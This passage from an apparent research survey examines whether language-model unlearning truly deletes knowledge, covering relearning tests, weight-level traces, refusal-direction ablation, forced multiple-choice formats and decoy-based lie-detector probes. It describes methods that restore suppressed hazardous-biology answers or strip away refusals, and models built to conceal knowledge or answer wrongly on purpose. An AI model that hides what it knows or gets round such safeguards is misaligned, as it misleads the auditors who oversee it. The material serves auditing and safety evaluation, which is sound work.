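More fragmentation is correlated with less recovery from examples but more recovery from the other two attacks, so an auditor can't tell from high fragmentation alone whether a model is safer. Peleg and colleagues suggest that recall from examples needs one coherent direction, while a search can exploit many, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the correlations and haven't tested it. The rows also use different measures, which might partly explain the change of sign.

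Only the result for examples in the prompt held up in an analysis restricted to runs that had kept their other abilities, with one run left out at a time. Even there, the examples recovered very little from any model, so the correlation is based on differences between models that are mostly close to zero.

### Traces in the weights

All these methods depend on a prompt that brings the knowledge into the residual stream. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, look at the weights directly. Their method, *vocabulary projection*, resembles the logit lens but starts from a vector stored in the model's weights, such as one of the MLP's value vectors $v_i$. Multiplying it by the output matrix gives one score per token,

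$$s_i = W_U\,v_i,$$

and the tokens with the highest scores show what the vector promotes when the model uses it. If they are "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Quidditch", the vector probably carries something about Harry Potter. Hong, Yu and colleagues collected hundreds of such *concept vectors* from two openly available language models into a benchmark, ConceptVectors.

They found that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and mostly stop the model from using them, as in the earlier example of a value vector that still carries "Lisbon" but is switched off. They also deleted the vectors directly, which removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract adversarially. This result supports the method by showing that the model needed the vectors to produce the knowledge. A probe reading alone does not provide this causal evidence.

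An intact concept vector is weaker evidence about a single fact than about a whole concept. A model trained on no text about Ilka Moravent would still have a vector that promotes "Lisbon", "Porto" and "Portugal", and unlearning her birth city should leave that vector intact. The connection from her name to the vector would identify the city, but a list of promoted tokens doesn't show what activates the vector.

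## How fast a model relearns, compared with one that never learned

If an unlearned model's weights still link Ilka Moravent to Lisbon, a little further training may bring the answer back. Researchers test this by retraining the model briefly and measuring how much of its lost accuracy returns. The test can detect information in the weights that never reaches the residual stream, which a probe would miss. But a model can also learn new facts during retraining, so a rise in accuracy is evidence of retained knowledge only if it exceeds the rise in a model that never learned the facts.

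### Training on some facts and scoring others

If we retrain the unlearned model and a never-exposed model on a sentence that gives Ilka Moravent's birth city, both will soon answer "Lisbon" when asked where she was born. Only a difference in speed could distinguish the two, as it did when Lee and colleagues compared their students with a never-exposed teacher. In a stricter design, the researcher retrains the model on half of the people in the forget set and scores it on the other half, whose birth cities the retraining data do not give.

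A rise in accuracy on the held-out half can still be misleading. Suppose 24 of the 48 people in the forget set were born in Lisbon, 12 in each half. These invented results show how many of the 24 held-out people each model gets right.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Never-exposed | 2 | 12 | 10 |

With retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy rises from 4 to 54 per cent, and the never-exposed model's rises from 8 to 50 per cent. The never-exposed model improves because it has learned from the retraining data that "Lisbon" is a good guess and now gives that answer for everyone. The unlearned model gains only two more correct answers than the never-exposed model, which could easily be chance, so its rise is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. If the never-exposed model had stayed at two correct answers, the same rise in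 the unlearned model would have been strong evidence.

Kaleem's dataset blocks this shortcut by spreading people evenly over twelve cities, so a model that always names the same city is right only about 8 per cent of the time. Real subjects have regularities that can't be removed by balancing the data. In virology, for example, a model can infer a good deal about half of the facts from the other half, so a never-exposed control matters more there.

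A never-exposed model can't correct for repair, however, because it has no damage to repair. Unlearning may leave a model bad at every question about birth cities, and training on anyone's birth city might fix that. To measure this effect, we can take a second copy of the unlearned model, retrain it on people it was never taught about, and score it on the same held-out forget people. Write $a_F(M)$ for the accuracy of model $M$ on those people after retraining on the other half of the forget set, and $a_U(M)$ for its accuracy after retraining on untaught people. With $A$ for the never-exposed model, the quantity we want is

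$$\left[a_F(M) - a_U(M)\right] - \left[a_F(A) - a_U(A)\right].$$

Suppose the unlearned model reaches 0.30 after retraining on forget people and 0.14 after retraining on untaught people, while the never-exposed model reaches 0.10 and 0.08. The differences are 0.16 and 0.02, so the result is 0.14. Subtracting the value for untaught people removes the effects of general repair and of practice with the sentence form. Subtracting the never-exposed model's difference then removes the effect of anything that can be inferred about one half of the forget set from the other.

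### How the test developed

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. One of their datasets, Random Birthdays, resembles Kaleem's in that the models learned its facts through fine-tuning. On these facts, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35 per cent after gradient difference and after RIA, a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, unlearning will look more thorough on facts learned through fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining.

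Deeb and Roger also found that the format of the text affects which method does better. Gradient difference did best when the unlearning data, the retraining data and the test were all multiple-choice questions and the loss was computed only on the answer. RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning texts covered related material but not necessarily the tested facts. A comparison in only one format could therefore favour either method, depending on the format.

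Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that a model can recover forgotten facts when retrained on data that includes none of them, which they call *benign relearning*. In one case, they retrained an unlearned model on general encyclopaedia-style information about the Harry Potter books, and it again produced passages it had memorised word for word. They conclude that current unlearning methods suppress outputs but do not make models forget robustly. Recitation is unusually good evidence of suppression because general information about a novel does not contain its sentences, so the exact words must already have been in the model's weights.

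*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that benign relearning is driven mainly by shared sentence structure, and that a shared topic, such as Harry Potter, plays only a limited role. Breaking up the repetitive structure of the forget set before unlearning weakened benign relearning and sped up forgetting.

This complicates the use of untaught people as a control. The retraining sentence "Someone Else was born in the city of Oslo" has the same form as the forget facts. If the form alone restores those facts, accuracy on the held-out forget people will rise in the control run too, and subtracting that rise will hide real recovery. When the difference between the runs is small, the researcher should therefore check the control run itself. If the unlearned model improves there and the never-exposed model does not, either suppressed facts have returned or repair has changed how the model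 guesses. Repair can't raise accuracy much above 8 per cent when cities are balanced.

Later work increasingly treats recovery as the main test. According to Kaleem, Xu and colleagues' *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) argues that we should judge unlearning by whether someone can reverse it, not by the model's output.

### Relearning in the suppressed references

Kaleem compares the gain on held-out people from the forget set with a control run on people the model was never taught about. He splits the 48 people in the forget set twice, so that each is held out at least once.

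The suppressed references have AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.80 on the two architectures. Their relearning gain is therefore higher than the never-exposed model's, as expected for models that still encode the cities, but it distinguishes them from that model less clearly than the probes and the logit lens do.

The lower end of that range is hard to interpret because this test has no noise floor. If relearning is as noisy as Kaleem's noisiest measures on Qwen3, where never-exposed seeds scored up to 0.63, then 0.65 is barely above the noise. Running the test on the two never-exposed models he had already trained would settle this.

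The present reference is also a poor upper end for Kaleem's position scale. The suppressed references lie at 1.3 to 3.2, beyond the present reference's 1, which would imply that a model that hides the cities knows them better than one that states them. This is probably because the present reference already gets every forget person right, so retraining can't raise its accuracy. The suppressed references start near 0.15 and have room to rise, so they are a more sensible comparison for an unlearned model that also starts low.

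### Six unlearned checkpoints and school mathematics

A 2026 study retrained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to avoid teaching them the tested facts. Other researchers had made the six versions, each using a different method to unlearn the biology part of WMDP. Two of the methods are RMU and NPO with an added term, ILU, that is meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Another, IDK-AP, tunes the model towards answering "I don't know".

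The table gives percentages of correct answers on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25. The original model scored 73.2 on the biology test.

| Method | Biology, before and after maths training | MMLU, before and after maths training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
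| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

RMU shows the largest effect, with its biology score rising by 41.4 points to within four points of the original model's, although its general knowledge score fell slightly. School mathematics problems don't teach virology, so nearly all the biology in those answers must already have been in the weights.

The gradient-difference checkpoint rose by 27.7 points on biology, but also by 29.8 on MMLU. It had scored at chance on everything before the maths training, which appears to have repaired its general ability to answer questions. The model may also have used hidden knowledge of the forgotten subject, but the scores don't distinguish that from the repair.

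The study did not include a model that had never read the hazardous material. It compared the maths-trained model with the original Llama, fine-tuned in the same way, which shows what the training does to a model that has the knowledge. A Llama that had never read the material would probably score well above 25 per cent. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered such material out of the pretraining data for a smaller model, which still scored 40 or 41 per cent on the same test, depending on the filter. Always choosing the longest answer on that test gives a score of 46 per cent.

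By that standard, IDK-AP at 40.4 and NPO with ILU at 44.3 may have regained no more knowledge than a never-exposed model would have. Whether NPO did, at 49.3, is unclear, particularly as both NPO checkpoints wrote incoherent text. RMU's 69.5 is far outside the range, and RMU with ILU is probably outside it too. These comparisons are rough because Llama-3-8B is a stronger model than the filtered ones, and a version of it that was never exposed to the material might score higher than 41.

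### Removing a direction instead of retraining

The same study also tested whether removing a single direction from the hidden states could restore the knowledge without training. One attempt checked whether the checkpoints were simply refusing to answer. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one such direction, so removing it should restore any knowledge hidden by refusal.

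Only one checkpoint, RMU with ILU, had a clean refusal direction. Removing that direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98 per cent to zero but did not improve the biology score, and the 95 per cent interval excluded any gain above 1.4 points. Refusal was therefore not holding back that checkpoint's answers. The knowledge may still have been there, since the maths training raised the same checkpoint's score by 23.8 points.

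We can learn little about refusal from the other five models. Removing the direction eliminated only some of RMU's refusals. IDK-AP refused none of the harmful requests even before the removal, although the original Llama refused 98 per cent of them. The remaining three produced text too degraded for the test to be very informative.

A different direction gave different results. The researcher estimated how unlearning had shifted the hidden states on the forgotten subject and removed that direction. We can express the effect as the share of the lost accuracy that returned:

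$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score after removal} - \text{score before removal}}{\text{original score} - \text{score before removal}}.$$

For RMU, the score rose from 28.0 to 53.9, recovering 57 per cent of the 45.2 points it had lost. The share recovered was 61 per cent for RMU with ILU, 64 for NPO and 19 for IDK-AP. Gradient difference and NPO with ILU showed no confirmed recovery. MMLU scores stayed flat, and removing random directions had no comparable effect.

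This is in one respect better evidence than retraining, because the intervention is the same for every question. One direction can't encode the right answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the answers must have come from the model. But the figures are the best results from several attempts, and some of the smaller gains may come from picking the best. Each of the four methods that train on outputs was tried with 16 combinations of settings.

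A correct choice among four options is also weak evidence that a model knows the answer to that question. The researcher therefore read what the two RMU checkpoints wrote when their answers changed from wrong to right after the direction was removed. The reasoning supported the answer in only 40 per cent of cases for RMU and 47 per cent for RMU with ILU. The reasoning contradicted the answer or the text was incoherent in 37 per cent of cases for RMU and 43 per cent for RMU with ILU. In the rest, the model chose the right option without supporting it.

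The study's baseline for those figures is the set of questions that each checkpoint got right both before and after. On these, the reasoning supported the answer in 63 and 60 per cent of cases, so much of the bad reasoning comes from general damage to the checkpoints and isn't specific to recovered answers. The percentages are consistent with samples of about thirty answers. If so, RMU's 40 and 63 per cent are 12 and 19 answers, and the difference could be due to chance. A smaller reading after the maths training, by someone who knew which answers were which, found a similar pattern. Multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge came back, but these samples are too small to estimate by how much.

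### Does a larger internal change mean more recovery?

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ask whether the internal effect of unlearning predicts what retraining will restore. They measure how sensitive the model's loss on a set of texts $C$ is to each weight:

$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

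A large value means that a small change to weight $i$ would noticeably alter the loss on those texts. They then compare the whole list of sensitivities before and after unlearning,

$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|} \times 100\%,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the unlearned ones. They are careful to say that a large shift is evidence of change, which could mean removal, suppression or rerouting.

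Researchers retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 50 documents from the forget set and measured how much accuracy the models regained on WMDP's biology and computer-security questions.

| Checkpoints | Shift on forget texts | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three methods that had barely changed the model | At most 0.08% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Five methods, including RMU and NPO | 6.1 to 7.6% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
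| Three methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, that had wrecked the model | 2.8 to 14.2% | 0 to 1.2 |

Across the eleven checkpoints, the shift and the recovery had a rank correlation of 0.65 ($p = 0.030$). Without the wrecked models, the correlation was 0.68, but with only eight checkpoints left it was no longer significant at the usual level ($p = 0.062$).

This correlation probably reflects how much accuracy each model had lost more than it reflects hidden knowledge. The methods that barely changed the model had also barely reduced its accuracy, so retraining had almost nothing to restore. RMU and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained about as much as they had lost. Gradient ascent brought accuracy down to chance, a relative loss of 55.1 per cent, which puts the original model at about 56 per cent. RMU's relative loss of 48.4 per cent is therefore about 27 points,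 and retraining restored 27.4. Adaptive-RMU lost about 30 points and regained 30.2. DPO had the largest shift of the five methods in the middle row, but it had lost only about 5 points and so had little to regain.

Dividing each recovery by the accuracy lost, as the six-checkpoint study did, would make the comparison more informative. On these estimates, RMU and Adaptive-RMU regained essentially all the accuracy they had lost. The correlation across methods might disappear if it were calculated using the share regained.

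Slow relearning does not necessarily mean that the knowledge was removed. The wrecked models' perplexity on ordinary text had risen by factors of roughly 100 to 1,000, and Ataee and Triantafillou attribute their low recovery to this general collapse. Such a model can recover more with different retraining. The gradient-difference checkpoint regained both its general ability and much of its biology score when it was trained on school mathematics.

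Ataee and Triantafillou report no control model that was never exposed to the material. The 50 documents come from the subject being tested, so they could have taught a model some of the answers. The three nearly unchanged models gained almost nothing from the documents, but they already knew the material, and a model that had never learned it might have gained more.

### Models that never read the subject

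O'Brien and colleagues provide the control that both of these studies lack. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A computing contract worth 476,000 dollars covered the pretraining runs, so a well-funded group can afford such control models but most researchers cannot.

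The filtered models were compared with unfiltered ones that had undergone *circuit breaking*. This method trains a model so that its hidden states on hazardous texts point at right angles to the original ones, while those on harmless texts stay the same. Like RMU, it disturbs hidden states, but the results may not carry over to RMU or NPO.

The original multiple-choice test could not reliably show what a model didn't know, because models could often pick the right answer without seeing the question. Three other language models got between 50 and 55 per cent right from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, and added a second test that scores the probability a model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 per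 cent and the filtered models 34 and 35. On the second test, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered models 24 and 27, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally effective. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did on the other test. Neither reduced general ability much.

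O'Brien and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of model by fine-tuning both on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The filtered models' unchanged scores show that this training does not supply the missing biology, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must have survived in their weights. The study of school mathematics lacked this control, a model that never learned the facts and received the same unrelated training.

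They also trained both kinds of model on hazardous-biology texts, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Training budgets vary widely between studies. The paper lists earlier work by Hu and colleagues, who used at most 8 steps, and by Deeb and Roger, who used at most 1,570. A model that relearned nothing in 8 steps might relearn a great deal in 1,000, so a claim that a model resists relearning means little without the training budget.

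The comparison on hazardous-biology texts is harder to interpret than the one on Wikipedia, because these texts can teach the tested facts to any model, and filtering removed more than those facts. The list of terms included "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis", which appear in much harmless research. A model that has read little about such topics will learn less easily from a virology paper, whether or not it knows the tested facts. O'Brien and colleagues found only minor effects on general abilities, which partly addresses this concern, but most of their general tests don't require research-level biology.

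### What context supplies

A filtered model lacks the facts but can still use them when they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, but the circuit-broken models did poorly even though it contained the answer.

A model that never learned a subject should still be able to answer a question when the answer is in its prompt, as the filtered models did. If a model that has undergone unlearning fails this test, ignorance doesn't explain its difficulty with the subject. The test detects the kind of suppression that disrupts how the model processes the topic. A model that had only lost access to a stored fact could pass, so passing is not evidence that the fact is gone. Further training on the subject also removed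 the circuit-broken models' disadvantage on questions that came with the abstract.

### What else can come back

Fast relearning can come from things other than the stored fact, and how far these matter depends on what the test asks.

A model may score badly because it no longer reliably picks one of the lettered options. To measure how much practice with the format raises scores, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice examples, after screening out hazardous biology. Both gained about two points on the harder version of the test. But those models had already seen many such questions, so an unlearned checkpoint that can barely produce an answer could gain much more.

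A failed experiment in the same paper shows that test scores can be misleading. The researchers put false information into the hazardous-biology texts and trained filtered models on them, hoping to make the models' ignorance more robust. Instead, the models' test scores often rose. False statements can't have taught the models true biology, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made them better at exploiting clues in the questions. In an unlearned model, a similar rise could easily be mistaken for the return of forgotten knowledge.

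**Related skills.** Someone who knows general virology will learn a particular virology result faster than someone who doesn't, even if neither has seen it before. The best control is therefore a model that lacks only the target facts. The filtered models come close for broad knowledge, but probably not for the research literature around the forgotten facts. This is a smaller problem for invented birth cities, because the never-exposed model has also learned the birth cities of the people in the retain set.

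Retraining can raise accuracy by repairing damage that unlearning caused. The gradient-difference checkpoint is the clearest example of general damage, but damage can also be confined to the forgotten subject. An over-suppressed model avoids the correct city, so it may get none of 48 people right when blind guessing would get four. If retraining ends the avoidance, accuracy rises from 0 to 8 per cent, even though the model hasn't learned or remembered anything. Recovery should therefore be measured from the never-exposed model's accuracy whenever the unlearned model starts below it.

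Unlearning usually changes the weights only a little, so an unlearned model may still be close to the weights that gave the answers. Kaleem suggests this as one reason models can relearn quickly even when probes find no linear trace of the facts in their hidden states. It is a serious alternative to suppressed knowledge as an explanation when a test scores the same facts it retrains on, because weights near a solution for one set of birth cities may also be near solutions for others. Retraining the model on people whose birth cities it was never taught, then scoring those same people, would show whether it learns any birth city unusually fast.

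Nearby weights are a weaker rival explanation when the test scores held-out facts. Ilka Moravent's birth city is arbitrary, and the retraining data neither state nor imply it. Only a few of the changes that would make the model fluent about birth cities again would also pair her name with Lisbon rather than Oslo or Madrid. If retraining on other people restores the correct city for many held-out people, at a rate above both controls, the unlearned weights must have contained information about who was born where. Whether we call that information a stored fact or a short path back to one, a never-exposed model has neither.

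## Telling refusal and concealment from ignorance

When a refusal-trained model reads "What is Ilka Moravent's birth city?", the token that opens a refusal competes with "Lisbon" to begin the reply. The refusal can win even if nothing has happened to the fact. Suppose the hidden state $h$ at the end of the prompt favours Lisbon over the other cities, and refusal training has taught an upper layer to add a vector $r$ to it. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the token scores are

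$$W_U(h + r) = W_U h + W_U r.$$

If $W_U r$ greatly raises the score of "I", as in "I can't help with that", and changes every city's score equally, the model declines to answer, but Lisbon's score still exceeds Oslo's by the same amount.

A question format that rules out "I" should then elicit "Lisbon". This won't work on a model that *conceals* the fact, which links her to Lisbon but answers "Oslo" because of its training or instructions. Such a model can pick Oslo from a list as easily as it can write it.

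### Refused in one format, answered in another

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on WMDP's 3,668 questions in two formats. For the open format, they removed the four answer options and reworded the questions where necessary. They asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, and counted the refusals. For the multiple-choice format, they asked the original questions and told the models to output only a letter.

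Llama refused in about 10 per cent of its open replies and Qwen in about 1 per cent, but both almost always gave a letter in the multiple-choice format. Llama was about as accurate on the questions it had mostly refused in open form as on those it had never refused. Refusals and correct answers were not significantly correlated. If Llama had been declining because it didn't know, its accuracy on the refused questions should have been lower.

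This is better evidence about why the model refuses than about how much it knows. O'Brien and colleagues showed that models can often guess the answers to these questions from the options, and guessing may contribute equally to both groups.

Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, a trained variant of the logit lens, to see where open and multiple-choice questions diverge. In Llama, they tracked the token "I" as a sign of refusal because it opened 99.5 per cent of refusals and only 1.7 per cent of other replies. In open questions, its probability rose gradually from around layer 11, and rose further for questions that Llama often refused. In Qwen, the rise started around layer 16. In multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the refusal token's probability stayed near zero.

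They then switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the recovery was small, and refusal did not return at all in Qwen.

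The instruction to give only a letter had a much larger effect. When the prompt listed the options without that instruction, Llama gave the refusal token a probability of about 0.5 on these questions. Adding the instruction cut this to 0.05. An auditor who lists the options without this instruction may therefore still get refusals.

Agreement between two checkpoints in one question format is weak evidence that they agree in another. Suppose a refusal-trained model and a never-exposed model both reply "I don't know" to every open question about the 48 forget people. If they must instead choose one of four cities by letter, the refusal-trained model might get 40 people right, while the never-exposed model gets about 12 by guessing. Matching checkpoints on the letter format alone is also inadequate, because it doesn't measure how often either model would refuse.

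Whether a model refuses can also depend on the language of the question. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked GLM-Z1-9B, a Chinese model, politically sensitive questions about China. It answered all 32 English questions accurately and in detail but refused some of the Chinese ones, including questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong. The English answers show, without a probe, that the model had facts it was withholding in Chinese.

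### How much a forced choice recovers

Forcing a choice doesn't necessarily bring out everything a model knows. Chen and colleagues' study of models that take images and text included two controls that make this measurable. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the profiles and faces of invented people, then made it refuse without changing its weights. The prompt-only control added an instruction to answer "I don't know". The steering control added a refusal vector to the hidden state at the last layer. They asked each version 120 four-option questions about the people it was meant to forget, first normally and then with an instruction to give only a letter.

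| Model | Correct, ordinary question (%) | Correct, forced choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present reference | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| Prompt-only control | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| Steering control | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| Their unlearning method | 5.0 | 15.8 |

Both controls appear to have forgotten everything until they are forced to choose a letter, when they score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But they still score about 20 points below the present reference, which has the same weights. The pressure to refuse apparently also interferes with the choice of letter, removing about half of the model's advantage over guessing. A low forced-choice score can therefore underestimate what a refusing model knows.

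Their own method trains on two signals. One lowers the probability of the answer's words, using a loss like NPO's. The other teaches the model to refuse by training it to copy a frozen version of itself that has been told it knows nothing about the person. The true answer is blocked from the frozen version's output. When they rotated the answer options to cancel any preference for a particular letter, the unlearned model scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for the present reference.

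That is close to guessing, but how much each signal contributed is less clear than the design suggests. Forced-choice accuracy was 50.0 per cent without the loss on the answer words, and 58.3 per cent, hardly below the present reference, without the refusal training. Lowering the answer's probability did little by itself, so some of the final drop may come from the same interference that affected the controls.

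Chance accuracy may also be the wrong baseline here, since a photograph can give clues to a person's age or occupation. Testing the checkpoint from before the profile training would show how well the model does from the photographs and options alone.

### Two reasons to refuse

An auditor who could read the reason for a refusal from a model's hidden states might not need to force an answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in hidden states between refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety. They built 213 sets of four closely matched questions, because existing tests of the two kinds of refusal use questions on different subjects and in different styles.

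A set of questions might start from the template "How can I find the phone number for ...?" One version names someone who doesn't exist, so the model should decline because there is nothing to know. Another names a real person whose number is private, so the model should decline for safety reasons. Each version has a similarly worded control question that the model should answer. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six of their models refused the first two questions and answered both controls.

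They also tried to control for training history, since developers of ordinary chat models may teach the two kinds of refusal at different stages and from undisclosed data. They took three chat models and trained a copy of each in the same order, first to decline questions beyond its knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests. The reverse order damaged general ability. This control is partial because the original models had already had some refusal training.

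For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for the control from the hidden state for the refused question, and averaged over all the sets:

$$d^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[h^{\ell}(x_i^{\text{refused}}) - h^{\ell}(x_i^{\text{control}})\right].$$

At the layer where the two resulting directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 0 means right angles and 1 means the same direction. The reported projections of each direction onto the line midway between the two, 0.92 to 0.95, follow from the cosine $c$ as $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, so they are not further evidence of overlap. Even two directions at right angles would each have a projection of 0.71.

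The logit lens gives some idea of what the two directions contain. Their shared part raises words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowers "yes" and "sure". The difference between them separates words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". This difference grows much larger in the last few layers, which Son and colleagues take to mean that refusal is determined before the reason for it. Part of the late increase may occur because hidden states usually have larger norms in later layers, which the measure doesn't correct for.

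A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was right on 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge cases, but a probe trained on the knowledge cases was right on only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety cases. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. But the knowledge cases mostly concern invented or nonexistent things, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help it with the safety cases.

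A model that knows a fact but says "I don't know" is a bigger difficulty for an auditor, and this experiment doesn't include one. Training a model to say "I don't know" about Ilka Moravent could produce the same internal direction as real ignorance, because both lead to the same kind of reply. In that case, an auditor could use the direction to predict the kind of refusal, but not to determine whether the model knows the fact.

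The overlap also depends on which prompts a researcher compares to compute each direction. Frank found political and safety directions almost at right angles in four of five models. His political direction is the difference between sensitive and neutral questions, whether or not the model refused them, so it may reflect the subject more than the refusal. In the remaining model, GLM-4-9B, the cosine between the two directions at an early layer was 0.93 with one set of political questions and 0.16 with a broader set.

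### Recognising a subject is not knowing the answer

Frank's study also shows that a successful probe may tell us little about why a model refuses. He trained linear probes to separate 24 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China from 24 matched controls. The probes were 100 per cent accurate in all nine models he tested, at every layer he examined. On Qwen3-8B, a probe separating questions about food from questions about technology also scored 100 per cent, and from layer 3 upwards, so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. Frank scored all these probes on the same prompts he had used to train them, so their perfect scores mean little.

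He therefore trained probes on five of the six sensitive subjects and tested them on the sixth. At the best layer for each model, accuracy was between 94 and 100 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for shuffled labels in a similar test on unseen prompts. The models seem to represent political sensitivity in general. But a model can recognise that a question about Tiananmen is sensitive without knowing what happened there, so even a perfect probe of this kind couldn't separate refusal from ignorance.

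Editing the hidden states could give more direct evidence, if it made a refusing model state the facts. With $\hat v$ for the political direction, Frank changed each hidden state to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component of $h$ along $\hat v$. The experiments on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20. At $\alpha = 8$, where refusals disappeared, the formula reverses the component and makes it seven times as large.

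The edited Qwen3-8B answered 1 per cent of the questions accurately across all settings. It named the wrong event 39 per cent of the time, sometimes naming Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship. But an edit this strong could also have damaged the answers by itself, so the errors don't show that the model lacked the facts.

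Three other models gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers both before and after the edit. On a panel of 32 answers, the number of accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and the number of evasive ones fell from 6 to 4, which is very weak evidence that the edit released suppressed knowledge. The English answers from GLM-Z1 are more convincing evidence.

A model can also withhold facts without refusing, which a count of refusals would not detect. Two newer Qwen models replied to all 16 of the Chinese questions, but an automated judge gave their replies the highest score for official propaganda.

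### A recognition test with decoys

When a model gives a wrong answer on purpose, an auditor needs some sign of which answer the model recognises as right. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test from police work. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto does the same with the options of a multiple-choice question and reads the response from the model's hidden states.

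Write $x_j$ for the hidden state at the last token of option $j$, after a chosen layer. Dingeto first takes a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal. For each question $q$ in the set, let $a_q$ be the hidden state for the correct option and $\bar b_q$ the average hidden state for the decoys. The probe's direction is

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}(a_q - \bar b_q),$$

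which is the average difference between a correct option and its decoys. For a new question, each option gets the score

$$r_j = x_j\cdot w,$$

and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. If Lisbon scores 2.1 and Oslo, Madrid and Paris score 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, the probe's answer is Lisbon, whatever the model says.

Dingeto tested the probe on several kinds of model. Other researchers had built two of them from Gemma-2-9B: a *password-locked* model, which shows its knowledge only when the prompt contains a password, and a *circuit-broken* model, whose hidden states on a chosen subject point away from those of the original model. The table gives the share of questions on which the probe picked the right option. Guessing would give 0.25. The last column covers questions the model gets wrong even when it is trying to answer.

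| Model | Known answers | Unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B after RMU | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU, biology | 0.36 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after NPO, biology | 0.38 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |

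The probe recovers concealed answers well, and ten known questions were enough for it to reach 0.82 on Gemma-2-9B. The models also seem to use the information it detects. When Dingeto added $w$ to the hidden states of a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. Not every accurate probe passes such a test. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) removed the direction of a probe with 77 per cent accuracy from Minerva-7B and recovered none of the correct answers that the model had suppressed.

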